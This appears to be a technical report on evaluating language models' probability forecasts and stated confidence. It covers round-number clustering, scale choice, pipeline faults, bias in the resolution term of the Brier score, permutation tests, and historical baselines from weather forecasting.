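Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, though. Its accuracy figures imply that Gemini gave a confidence of 100 to about 60% of its wrong answers. A right answer can at best tie with those, and ties count as half, so Gemini's AUC can't exceed 0.4 + 0.6/2 = 0.70, but the paper reports 0.79. Gemini's reported entropy is also too low. Sorting its answers into three groups (100, the next two values, and everything else) gives an entropy of 1.16 bits, and dividing the groups further can't reduce that. The reported entropies for the two Qwen models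 are too low for the same reason. Either some of the figures are wrong or they describe different sets of answers, so the AUC and entropy columns deserve less trust than the counts.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) independently found clustering in two other models on four sets of classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The five most common confidence values covered 92% of the answers from Qwen3-32B and 96% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On one of the sets, Qwen3-32B used only eight values.

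Dai and Wang attribute the clustering to how often certain numbers appear in training text. They found that before sampling, two open models, LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B, assigned 92% and 94% of the probability over confidence values to multiples of five. This shows that the preference exists before sampling, but not that training text caused it. The preference also remains after sampling at a temperature of 1, where 88% of GPT-5.2's confidence values on the MMLU questions were multiples of five.

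The tendency to give round numbers could easily carry over to forecasts of events. The cluster of values at 90 and above is less likely to carry over, because it partly reflects how often these models answer test questions correctly. On a question set with a base rate of 30%, a forecaster would have little reason to answer 95% so often.

### Changing the scale

If models' confidence ratings cluster on familiar numbers, a different scale might produce better ratings. Dai and Wang tested this mainly with meta-d′ ("meta-d-prime"), a measure from psychology that captures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

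To compute meta-d′, the evaluator picks a cut-off for "high" confidence and finds how often the model's confidence was above it when the model was right and how often when it was wrong. Meta-d′ is the distance between these two rates, measured in standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model has high confidence in 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the distance is about 1.4. If the rates are equal, the distance is zero and the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also divide meta-d′ by d′, a matching measure of performance on the task itself, to allow for differences in difficulty. A ratio of 1 means the confidence reports lose none of the available information, and a lower ratio means they lose some.

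A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best results. For this comparison the researchers added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B.

| Scale | Average ratio over seven models |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.76 |

Every model did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale. GPT-5.2 improved least, from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama-3-8B improved from 0.71 to 0.79. The six main models also had a lower ECE there. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, entropy rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, so the model spread its answers more widely even though it had fewer numbers to choose from.

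The cut-off may explain some of the poor results on the coarsest scales. The researchers set it at 90% or 95% of the range. On the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, only the top number is above either cut-off, so a confidence of 9 out of 10 doesn't count as high.

Merdjanovska and colleagues compared confidence scales of 0–9 and 0–100 and found almost no difference in how well confidence helped to decide which answers to reject. The score for this went from 0.713 with 0–9 to 0.716 with 0–100 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.771 to 0.773 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This agrees with the similar results for 0–10 and 0–100 in the table above, but the advantage of 0–20 still lacks an independent test. Each step on the 0–20 scale is also worth five percentage points, so a forecaster can't use it to express 1% or 2%, which matters for rare events.

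Dai and Wang also tried ranges with odd limits, to test whether models use a scale or just repeat familiar numbers. With a range of 0–73, where 73 means absolute certainty, 71% to 83% of the answers were multiples of five, although a model that used the scale properly would have no reason to prefer them. The ratio fell for all six models, for example from 0.92 to 0.85 for GPT-5.2. Ranges of 14–86 and 7–79 gave nearly the same results. With a range of 3–38, 58% to 68% of the answers were multiples of five, and 9% to 21% were well outside the permitted range.

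Raising the lower limit also made the confidence reports worse. On a scale from 60 ("no confidence at all") to 100, the models kept answering near the top, and the ratio fell to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The unusual ranges reduced both the share of round numbers and the quality of the confidence reports, so a drop in round numbers does not prove that the reports have improved.

### When a count misleads

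GPT-5.2 had the highest reported AUC of the six models, but both LLaMA models used more distinct values and had higher entropy. Requiring a fixed minimum number of distinct values can therefore exclude useful forecasts and admit useless ones.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) set such a minimum before collecting their data, requiring at least three distinct values from each model on each of six groups of questions. One model, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, could choose from five labels but used essentially two, "certain" and "no idea", so the rule excluded its stated confidence from all six groups. That avoided a meaningless comparison between models, but the same rule would exclude forecaster C and accept forecaster D.

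The same study shows how clustering can make ECE misleadingly low. On 842 questions, the researchers compared the models' recalibrated stated confidence with how often ten sampled answers to the same question agreed. The models answered about 28% of the questions correctly, and their recalibrated confidence stayed close to that rate.

| Measure of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
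| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the ECE but also half the resolution, and its Brier score was worse.

A small benchmark on bird taxonomy has both problems. In the forum post *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, DanRKAlex (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 54 items each. The models gave low, middle and high estimates of the size of bird groups (genera, families and orders). The author chose this subject because models should know something about it, but taxonomists still regularly split and merge species.

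Claude Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Claude Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated. GPT-4o looked best calibrated by ECE because its confidence and accuracy both hardly varied and happened to match, as with the forecaster who always says 30%.

These results are only illustrations, because 54 items per model are too few to show which model is better. The author estimates that separating Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Opus 4.8 would take about 1,000 items, and separating Sonnet 5 from Opus would take over 3,000. In another write-up, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, the author also doubts whether the models fully understood the request for percentiles.

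With so few items, flat forecasters also have an advantage on ECE. A perfectly calibrated forecaster that spread 54 yes-or-no forecasts evenly over ten bins would have an expected ECE of about 0.14 from chance alone, because each bin would hold only five or six outcomes. A forecaster that correctly gave every item 50% would have an expected ECE of about 0.05.

### Pipeline faults that look like collapse

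Sometimes the model's answers vary, but the software that collects them makes them look alike. An evaluator can detect this from the table of values if they have also kept the original text.

**Default values.** When a program can't read a probability from a model's answer, some programs substitute a fixed number. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) uses 0.5. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a system for testing and training forecasting models, replaces an unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all outcomes, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. It still counts the answer as a failure, so readers can see how many failures there were.

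If unreadable answers are given a default value, usually 50%, the table shows a spike at exactly that value, equal in size to the number of unreadable answers. That number can be large for individual models. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgements, could not extract a yes or no from 7% of responses overall, but from 28% for Qwen3 30B and 22% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose that a quarter of the answers in each of C's two groups were unreadable and were recorded as 50%. C would then have 90 forecasts of 10%, 60 of 60% and 50 of 50%. This fault would make C's forecasts look more varied, raising the distinct-value count from 2 to 3 and the entropy from 0.97 to 1.54 bits. It would also make them look less informative, lowering the resolution from 0.060 to 0.045 and worsening the Brier score from 0.150 to 0.175.

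Recording unreadable answers as missing is safer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) asks the model once more and, if the second answer is also unreadable, leaves the entry empty. Missing entries can still distort the results if a model fails more often on hard questions, so the evaluator should report how many there are. Ghosh and colleagues checked their two-label model's answers and found that their program could read at least 99% of them, so the lack of variety came from the model.

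**Clipping** limits probabilities to a fixed range. Turtel and colleagues used 0.1% to 99.9%, which turns forecasts of 0%, 0.02% and 0.05% all into 0.1%. In the table, clipping appears as spikes at the two limits, with no values beyond them.

Trained models can also produce a real cluster of forecasts near 0% and 100%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model trained without safeguards that put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0% or 100%. In one case the model described the probability as "almost zero" in its reasoning, then gave 0.000 as its final answer. Clipping would change such answers to 0.1%, so a claim of certainty would look the same as a forecast of 0.1%.

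**Rounding in storage.** If a database keeps one decimal place of a probability between 0 and 1, then 1%, 2% and 4% all become 0, and the forecaster can have at most 11 distinct values. If it keeps only whole numbers, every forecast becomes 0 or 1. The table then shows only evenly spaced values. A model that tends to give round numbers usually makes exceptions, such as the 3% to 11% of answers in Dai and Wang's study that were not multiples of five, whereas rounding by software leaves none. Comparing a few stored values with the original text shows whether they were rounded in storage. It does not show whether the lost digits carried any information, which researchers studying human experts have tested by rounding forecasts on purpose.

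**Numbers copied from the prompt.** Prompts often include example values, which a model may repeat. The confidence prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines 0, 70 and 100, and the prompt used by Merdjanovska and colleagues has a sample answer of 85%. Neither paper shows that models copied these numbers, and Qwen3-32B's most common value on the film reviews was 95%, not 85%. Copying would produce a spike at the exact number in the prompt, which would be easier to detect if models rarely chose that number otherwise.

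Researchers can check this by changing the example and seeing whether the spike moves. Dai and Wang ran a similar test by changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97. If Gemini had been repeating the upper limit, most of its answers should have moved from 100 to 97. But 94% of them were multiples of five, so at most 6% can have been 97.

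## Estimating resolution from a limited number of questions

Resolution calculated from a limited number of questions is usually above zero, even when the forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes. Suppose a model picks one of ten values at random for each of the 200 questions, like the die that imitated forecaster D. About 20 questions receive each value, and the 60 events that happen won't divide evenly among the ten groups. One group may contain four of them and another nine. Murphy's formula counts these chance differences as resolution.

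### How much resolution chance produces

To measure the accidental part, keep every forecast where it is and shuffle the outcomes, dealing the 60 yeses and 140 noes to the questions at random. The forecasts then carry no information about the outcomes. In a group of nₖ questions, the share of yes outcomes averages b, the base rate, with variance

b(1 − b)/nₖ × (N − nₖ)/(N − 1),

where N is the number of questions. The second factor is there because a yes dealt to one group can't go to another. Resolution weights each group by nₖ/N, which cancels the nₖ in the denominator. Over K groups, the terms N − nₖ add up to N(K − 1), so

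expected resolution = b(1 − b) × (K − 1)/(N − 1).

The expected value depends on the number of groups but not on their sizes. For ten groups and 200 questions at a 30% base rate, it is 0.21 × 9/199, or about 0.0095. The table gives the expected value for other cases, along with the approximate level that a useless forecaster exceeds one time in 20.

| Groups | Average, 200 questions | Exceeded 1 time in 20 | Average, 1,000 questions | Exceeded 1 time in 20 |
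|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

A model that uses 20 different values on 200 questions therefore has an expected resolution of 0.02 even if its forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes. That is a third of what forecaster C achieved through real discrimination. On a benchmark as small as the 54 bird items, the expected resolution from chance alone with ten groups would be 9/53, or 17%, of the uncertainty term.

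If every forecast is unique, K equals N and the formula gives a resolution equal to the whole uncertainty term, the case Prati and Johari describe. This figure is meaningless until the evaluator merges some of the forecast values.

### Testing against zero

The same shuffling provides a test of whether a forecaster's resolution is more than chance would produce:

1. Group the questions by stated probability and calculate the resolution.
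2. Shuffle the outcomes among the questions, leaving the forecasts in place.
3. Recalculate the resolution with the same groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle and the calculation until there are 9,999 shuffled values.
5. Count the shuffled values at least as high as the real one, add one, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value, the probability that a useless forecaster would do this well.

For forecaster C, practically no shuffle will reach 0.060, so the p-value is 0.0001, the lowest that 9,999 shuffles allow.

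There is also a shortcut that needs no shuffling. The quantity

N × resolution / uncertainty term

is Pearson's chi-square statistic for the table of groups against outcomes. For a useless forecaster it follows approximately a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. C's value is 200 × 0.060/0.21, or about 57, with one degree of freedom. A useless forecaster would exceed 3.84 one time in 20 and would reach 57 less than once in a trillion. The counterpart for the log score is 2N times the mutual information in natural units, which gives 59 for C. Both approximations become unreliable when groups are small. A common rule of thumb asks for at least five expected yes outcomes and five expected noes in each group, and where the data fall short, the shuffles are safer.

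The forecaster in the first section looked slightly informative because its 20%, 30% and 40% events happened 26%, 30% and 34% of the time. Its resolution is 0.0008, and its chi-square statistic is 0.76 with two degrees of freedom, for a p-value of 0.68. A useless forecaster that used three values would have an average resolution of 0.002 on 200 questions, so this result gives no reason to think that the forecasts are informative.

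Like resolution itself, neither test distinguishes forecasts that tend to be higher when the event happens from forecasts that tend to be lower. Shuffling the outcomes and recalculating AUC solves this, because only high values then count as evidence of skill.

### Choosing the bins

When a forecaster uses many different probabilities, the evaluator has to group some of them into bins, and the choice of bins can change the results a great deal. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) shows this with 86 daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger. It plots observed frequency against stated probability for one forecasting method using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and the three curves are drastically different. One has a sharp spike near 25% that comes from a sparsely filled bin.

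Language models add a difficulty because they tend to answer in multiples of five. With bins ten points wide, an answer of 20% falls on an edge, so whether it is grouped with 15% or 25% depends on which edge the bins include. If a model uses a dozen values, the evaluator can group answers by exact value instead and merge rare values with their neighbours. The evaluator should choose the groups before looking at the outcomes. Anyone who tries several sets of bins and keeps the one with the highest resolution must repeat that search on every shuffle, or the p-value will be too low.

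The two terms that Stephenson and colleagues add to Murphy's identity come from differences between forecasts in the same bin. Within a bin, let p̄ be the average forecast and f the observed frequency. The average squared error is then

(p̄ − f)² + f(1 − f) + variance of the forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes,

with the variance and covariance taken within the bin. The first two terms are the ones in Murphy's derivation. The last two are zero only if all forecasts in the bin are equal, or if they happen to cancel.

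Suppose a bin from 20% to 30% holds 50 forecasts of 22%, of which 5 resolve yes, and 50 of 28%, of which 15 resolve yes. The average forecast is 25% and the observed frequency is 20%, so the first two terms give 0.1625. Adding the within-bin variance of 0.0009 and subtracting twice the covariance of 0.003 gives the true score, 0.1574. A positive covariance suggests that the bin has merged questions the forecaster had told apart. Narrower bins would recover that resolution but also increase the part of the measured resolution that is due to chance.

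### Correcting the bias

An evaluator who wants an estimate of resolution, and not just a test, can subtract the part expected from chance. Ferro and Fricker (2012) proposed a correction after showing that the standard formulas overestimate the calibration penalty and underestimate the uncertainty term. Resolution can err in either direction. It is usually too high, but for a nearly perfect forecaster it is slightly too low, because there is hardly any random variation within the groups and resolution inherits the error in the uncertainty term. In this report's notation, the corrected value is

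resolution − (1/N) Σ nₖfₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1) + b(1 − b)/(N − 1),

where the sum covers groups with at least two questions. If every group has two or more, the correction removes exactly the chance average when outcomes are shuffled. For C it changes 0.0600 to 0.0594. It does nothing for a forecaster that never repeats a value, since no group then enters the sum.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on simulated forecasts of events with a 30% base rate. Each of the 100 trials had 250 forecasts that took six values, and the true resolution was 0.029. On average, the standard estimate was 0.0032 too high and the corrected one was 0.0003 too low. But the estimates varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 0.008, so chance affected a single trial's estimate more than bias did, and the correction did little to reduce that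 variation.

Corrected values can be negative. Forecaster D had exactly six yes outcomes in each group of 20, which is more even than chance would normally produce, and its corrected resolution is −0.010. Siegert suggests shrinking the correction just enough to keep every term within its possible range. That makes sense for a single report, but an average over several question sets should include the negative values, because removing them brings back an upward bias.

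Ferro and Fricker also proved that no formula can completely remove the bias from all the terms. A different approach is to estimate the group frequencies on some questions and score them on others. Bröcker, in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, warns that the standard split overstates how well a forecaster would score after recalibration. This happens because the split corrects the probabilities using the same outcomes that it then scores. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, recommend fitting the correction on a separate set of questions, or rotating which part of the data is used for the fitting.

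Estimating resolution on held-out questions tends to give too low a value, whereas the standard estimate tends to be too high. Suppose a useless forecaster gives each of ten values to 20 questions, and the evaluator uses the frequencies from half of each group to predict the other half. The ten fitted frequencies are mostly noise, so they predict new questions worse than a single base rate does, and the estimated resolution averages about −0.019. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence of resolution than a positive standard estimate, but a weak forecaster may look useless.

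### Replacing bins with a rising curve

Dimitriadis and colleagues fit the same kind of non-decreasing curve as Prati and Johari, a technique called isotonic regression, so that they don't have to choose bins. Their method, CORP, starts with the observed frequency at each stated value, ordered from the lowest value to the highest. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower frequency than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two groups and uses their combined frequency. It repeats this until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise.

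Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% to four groups of 20 questions, and 4, 2, 6 and 5 questions in each group, respectively, resolve yes. The observed frequencies are 20%, 10%, 30% and 25%. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm merges the first two groups at 15% and the last two at 27.5%, because in each pair the frequency falls as the forecast rises. This produces two bins without anyone having to choose them. Resolution is 0.0055 with the four original groups and 0.0039 with the merged bins, which is lower because the method treats the two reversals as noise.

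The split then follows Siegert's interpretation, using the fitted frequencies as the corrected forecasts. The paper calls resolution "discrimination". The terms are never negative, they add up exactly without within-bin terms, and they match Murphy's whenever the observed frequencies already rise with the forecast. At Niamey, the uncertainty term was 0.244.

| Forecast | Brier score | Calibration penalty | Discrimination |
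|---|---|---|---|
| ENS, a 52-member weather-model ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| EMOS, the same ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| EPC, based on past climate | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Logistic, a statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The raw ensemble scores worse than a constant forecast, but it appears to separate wet days from dry ones better than two of the methods that score better overall.

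CORP reduces the accidental resolution but doesn't eliminate it. If all N forecasts differ, shuffled outcomes give an average of

b(1 − b) × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/(N − 1).

For 200 questions at a 30% base rate, this is 0.005, which is about what six fixed groups would produce and far below the 0.21 from grouping by exact value. For the 86 days at Niamey, it is about 0.012, as large as the gap between the ensemble and the climate-based forecast, so we can't tell from these data which of the two discriminates better. The permutation test also works with CORP, as long as the evaluator refits the curve after every shuffle.

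The paper also draws bands around its curves by assuming the forecasts are calibrated, generating outcomes from the stated probabilities, and refitting many times. These bands test only calibration, so the curve for a forecaster that always says 30% can fall well inside them.

### Formal inference for resolution

Until recently, evaluators could test whether two forecasters' Brier scores differed but had no established test for a difference in resolution. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) provides one. It replaces the rising curve of isotonic regression, which can overfit, partly for that reason, with a straight line fitted to outcomes against forecasts. With squared error, discrimination is then r² × b(1 − b), where r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For a useless forecaster, this averages b(1 − b)/(N − 1), the same as for two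 groups, however many values the forecaster uses.

However, a line can't capture every pattern. The earlier forecaster whose 30% group contained most of the events, while its 20% and 40% groups contained few, has a resolution of 0.04 but a correlation of zero, so the linear version gives it no credit. The linear version also gives credit to an inverted forecaster, whose line slopes downwards, so the evaluator should check the sign of the slope.

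Comparing two forecasters is harder than testing one because the estimates behave differently near zero. The difference between the estimates is approximately normal in large samples if both forecasters have some discrimination, but if neither has any, each estimate follows a chi-square-type distribution. For a test at the 5% level that covers both cases, Dimitriadis and Puke require that the normal test reject equality and that at least one forecaster's discrimination differ from zero at the 2.5% level. The procedure is cautious, but in simulations with 500 observations where the forecasters differed only in discrimination, it detected the difference more often than a test on total scores did.

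They applied it to 154 quarters of American inflation forecasts from a survey of professional forecasters and a survey of consumers. Overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.284), but the professionals discriminated significantly better (p = 0.037). For the consumers, the data were compatible with no discrimination.

Their financial example is closer to a degenerate forecast. Banks estimate a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. One traditional method calculates this figure from the previous 250 trading days, so the figure changes slowly. It was the only one of three methods to pass a standard calibration test, but its discrimination was 0.54, compared with 1.64 and 1.83 for the others. Dimitriadis and Puke observe that calibration is fairly easy to achieve when forecasts are nearly constant.

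### Repeated answers and related questions

All of these calculations need the correct N. Suppose a model gives only two forecast values, repeats the same answer in all five rollouts of each of 200 questions, and has a resolution of 0.0025. With N = 200, the chi-square statistic is 2.4 and the p-value is 0.12. Entering the rollouts as 1,000 separate forecasts raises the statistic to 11.9 and lowers the p-value to 0.0006, although there are still only 200 questions. The remedy is to shuffle outcomes between questions, so that all five rollouts of a question receive the same shuffled outcome.

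Related questions cause a milder version of the same problem. Twenty questions about seats in one election may all turn on a single national swing. For clusters of m forecasts each, the variance of the covariance between forecasts and outcomes is larger than independence would imply by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × rₒ × rₚ,

where rₒ is the correlation between two outcomes in the same cluster and rₚ is the correlation between two forecasts. With 20 clusters of ten questions, an rₒ of 0.3 and an rₚ of 0.5, the factor is 2.35, and the 200 questions are worth about 85 independent ones. Rollouts of one question are the extreme case, since their outcomes are identical and rₒ is 1.

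Shuffling individual outcomes breaks up these clusters and produces p-values that are too small. If the clusters are the same size, the evaluator can instead swap whole sets of outcomes between them. Shuffling only within clusters tests only whether the model can distinguish between seats in the same election, and ignores any skill at predicting the swing.

To put an interval around an estimate, the evaluator can draw whole clusters at random with replacement, keeping every question and rollout in each, then recalculate resolution and repeat this a few thousand times. Resampling adds its own chance variation, which makes the resampled resolutions higher on average than the original estimate, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of resolution. The method is more useful for the difference between two models on the same questions, especially if they have similar numbers of groups.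 It also needs a reasonable number of clusters. If all 200 questions concern one election, there is only one cluster, and resampling cannot show how the model would do on the next election.

Weather data have a similar problem, because wet days tend to follow wet days. Siegert's error estimates assume that forecasts are independent. Even under that assumption, ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden gave a resolution of 0.054, plus or minus about 0.007.

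### How many questions are enough

A forecaster who splits the questions into equal halves, in which 20% and 40% of the events happen, has a resolution of 0.01 at a 30% base rate. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing that resolution from zero at the 5% level, an evaluator needs about 165 independent questions if the forecaster uses two groups, 250 if it uses five and 330 if it uses ten. With the clustering in the example above, the two-group case needs nearly 390. Halving the resolution doubles each of these numbers.

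Detecting a difference in Brier scores takes more data. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) introduce *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters on prediction markets. They calculate that showing a 0.02 advantage over market prices takes about 350 resolved predictions at the same 80% power, and that a 0.01 advantage takes about four times as many. Halving the resolution to be detected only doubles the number needed, because resolution is already a squared difference between frequencies.

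Measuring resolution precisely takes many more questions than detecting it. With 165 questions in two equal groups, a resolution estimate of 0.01 has a standard error of about 0.007. Reducing the standard error to 0.001 would take about 8,000 questions. That would be enough to distinguish a model with a resolution of 0.010 from one at 0.014 with some confidence.

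## Choosing a baseline, as weather forecasters do

Resolution measures an improvement over a constant forecast at the base rate, so its meaning depends on whether that constant is the right forecast to beat. Meteorologists have argued about baselines since 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May of that year he forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled Finley's monthly figures into one table:

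| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| "No tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

Gilbert proposed a score that discounts lucky hits. Anyone who placed 100 tornado forecasts at random would expect 100 × 51/2,803 = 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted this number from Finley's 28 hits, and also from the 123 occasions when Finley forecast a tornado, one occurred, or both. He then divided the first result by the second to get 26.2/121.2 = 0.216.

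The philosopher C. S. Peirce imagined a mix of predictions from an infallible forecaster and a random one. His score is the share that the infallible forecaster would have to make to match Finley's record, which is 52%. It equals the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28/51) minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he raised a false alarm (72/2,752). For a forecaster who uses only two values, it also equals twice the AUC minus one, so Finley's AUC was 0.76. Peirce's score and Gilbert's are both zero for a forecaster who never predicts a tornado.

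The mathematician M. H. Doolittle published a third score in 1885, which gave Finley 0.142. The score equals the resolution of Finley's forecasts (0.0025) divided by the uncertainty term (0.0179), so Doolittle found this ratio 88 years before Murphy's identity. He also showed that a forecaster who is wrong every time gets a perfect score of 1, just as that forecaster would get the highest possible resolution.

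Finley's forecasts therefore contained information. Tornadoes followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and only 0.9% of the others. If we treat his forecasts as probabilities of 100% and 0%, his Brier score is 0.034, almost twice the 0.018 of a constant forecast at the base rate. Replacing those probabilities with 28% and 0.9% lowers his score to 0.015.

### Which base rate to beat

In 1889 the meteorologist H. H. Clayton argued that everyone ought to know the climate of the place where they live, so a forecast has value only if it improves on well-known facts about that climate. For this reason, forecasters use climatology, the forecast of the long-run frequency, as a baseline. According to the Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation*, the usual standard is a 30-year average. The baseline matters most for rare or very common events because, as Mason (2008) notes, a forecaster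 can easily get a low Brier score on them by staying close to 0 or 1. A Brier score of 0.018 would be extraordinary on the 200 questions used in earlier sections, but a forecaster with no skill could get it on Finley's tornadoes.

Clayton also objected that Gilbert had used the frequency of tornadoes in the same months he was scoring. A forecaster can't know that frequency in advance. If c is the historical rate and b the rate in the questions being scored, a constant forecast of c has a Brier score of

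b(1 − b) + (c − b)².

Suppose that similar questions resolved yes 40% of the time in the past, but only 30% of the 200 questions being scored do. Always forecasting 40% scores 0.22, and always forecasting 30%, which requires hindsight, scores 0.21. A model that scores 0.215 beats only the first baseline. The historical rate is the fairer baseline for judging whether the model was useful, since a user could have known it at the time. But a model can beat it by guessing the new overall rate for every question, without distinguishing between any of them. To detect degenerate forecasts, the evaluator should use the rate in the set being scored, which is also the rate used to calculate resolution.

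### The reliability diagram

Weather forecasters check a set of probabilities by plotting observed frequency against stated probability, with one point for each group of forecasts. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. *Forecast verification*, an online guide from the Joint Working Group (JWGFVR), describes two more lines that help show whether the forecasts are informative.

The no-resolution line is horizontal, at the base rate. If all the points lie on it, events are equally common whatever the forecaster said. The no-skill line runs halfway between the no-resolution line and the diagonal. Its position follows from Murphy's identity, in which group k raises the skill score if its contribution to resolution exceeds its calibration penalty:

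(fₖ − b)² > (pₖ − fₖ)².

This holds when the observed frequency fₖ is closer to the stated probability pₖ than to the base rate b. The boundary is fₖ = (pₖ + b)/2, a line with half the slope of the diagonal.

With a base rate of 30%, forecaster A, who always forecasts 30%, has a single point, where all three lines cross. Forecaster D, whose ten values are unrelated to the outcomes, has ten points along the no-resolution line. Forecaster E forecasts 2% for a group in which 10% of the events happen and 98% for a group in which 60% do. The boundary at 2% is (2 + 30)/2 = 16%, and the first group's rate of 10% is below it, so that group raises E's skill. The boundary at 98% is 64%, and the second group would have to be above it to raise E's skill, so its rate of 60% lowers it.

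A flat curve means low resolution, but a steep one can mislead if hardly any forecasts lie at its ends. Forecasters therefore add a histogram of how often they used each probability. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* gives an example for seasonal temperatures with a base rate of 20%. Events forecast at 65% happen about 55% of the time, so these forecasts are overconfident, but 55% is still well above the no-skill boundary of 42.5%. The histogram shows that such high forecasts were uncommon. The Met Office warns that a system whose histogram peaks near the long-run frequency tells planners little more than that frequency does.

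Points also scatter by chance, so *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) uses resampling to draw bars that show how much scatter to expect.

### The joint distribution, and sharpness subject to calibration

The reliability diagram uses only part of the data. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, start instead from the joint distribution of forecasts and observations, which records how often each forecast occurred with each outcome. For forecaster C on the 200 questions, it consists of four counts:

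| Forecast | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 108 |
| 60% | 48 | 32 |

The table's rows show how often C used each forecast and how often the events then happened. Murphy and Winkler call this breakdown the calibration-refinement factorization, and it contains all the information in the reliability diagram and its histogram. The columns show that C gave the higher forecast to 80% of the questions that resolved yes and to 23% of those that resolved no. AUC depends only on these two percentages.

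Reading down the columns reveals the flaw in both A and D, whose forecasts have the same distribution before yes and no outcomes. A's forecasts never change, and D's are unrelated to the outcomes, although a histogram of all D's forecasts would not show this. A forecaster with K forecast values has 2K counts, so no single score can preserve all the information in them.

Gneiting and colleagues combine the two properties in one rule, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. The evaluator first checks which forecasters are calibrated, then prefers the sharpest of them. For yes-or-no questions, sharpness here means forecast spread, which equals resolution when the forecasts are calibrated. The rule therefore favours C over A and excludes E, which has more spread than either but is not calibrated.

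Applied strictly, the rule can pick the worse forecaster. If C said 12% and 62% instead of 10% and 60%, it would no longer be calibrated, and A would win by default, even though C's Brier score would be 0.1504, far better than A's 0.21. A proper scoring rule weighs the two properties against each other, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how much miscalibration to allow.

Passing a calibration check on the whole set is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, one forecaster gives each task at random to one of three students, who all make systematic errors. The errors offset each other, so the combined forecasts pass the standard check almost perfectly. Gneiting and colleagues call calibration "complete" when it holds in every subsequence of the forecasts. Checking calibration within subsets can also expose a forecaster who always says 30%, if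 the subsets have different base rates.

### When a question set mixes categories

Suppose that 100 of the 200 questions are about whether a minister will resign this month, and 10% of them resolve yes. The other 100 are about whether the home side will win a football match, and 50% resolve yes. A forecaster who knows these rates but nothing about any particular minister or match gives 10% for every resignation question and 50% for every match question.

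The overall base rate is 30%, and each category's base rate differs from it by 0.20. The pooled resolution is therefore 0.5 × 0.20² + 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.04, the Brier score is 0.17 and the AUC is 0.74. Within each category, the forecaster always gives the same probability, so resolution is zero and AUC is 0.50.

This forecaster has the same numbers as the best one in the first section's table. Those inspectors had no other way to tell which failures were likely, so a split into 50% and 10% helped them. But if the two groups had been transformers and cables, and the inspectors already knew how often each kind fails, they would have learned nothing from the split.

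To separate the two kinds of knowledge, let vⱼ be category j's share of the questions and bⱼ its base rate. The uncertainty term splits into

b(1 − b) = Σ vⱼbⱼ(1 − bⱼ) + Σ vⱼ(bⱼ − b)².

In the example, this is 0.21 = 0.17 + 0.04. Anyone who can recognise a question's category can obtain the 0.04, but the remaining 0.17 requires knowledge of individual questions.

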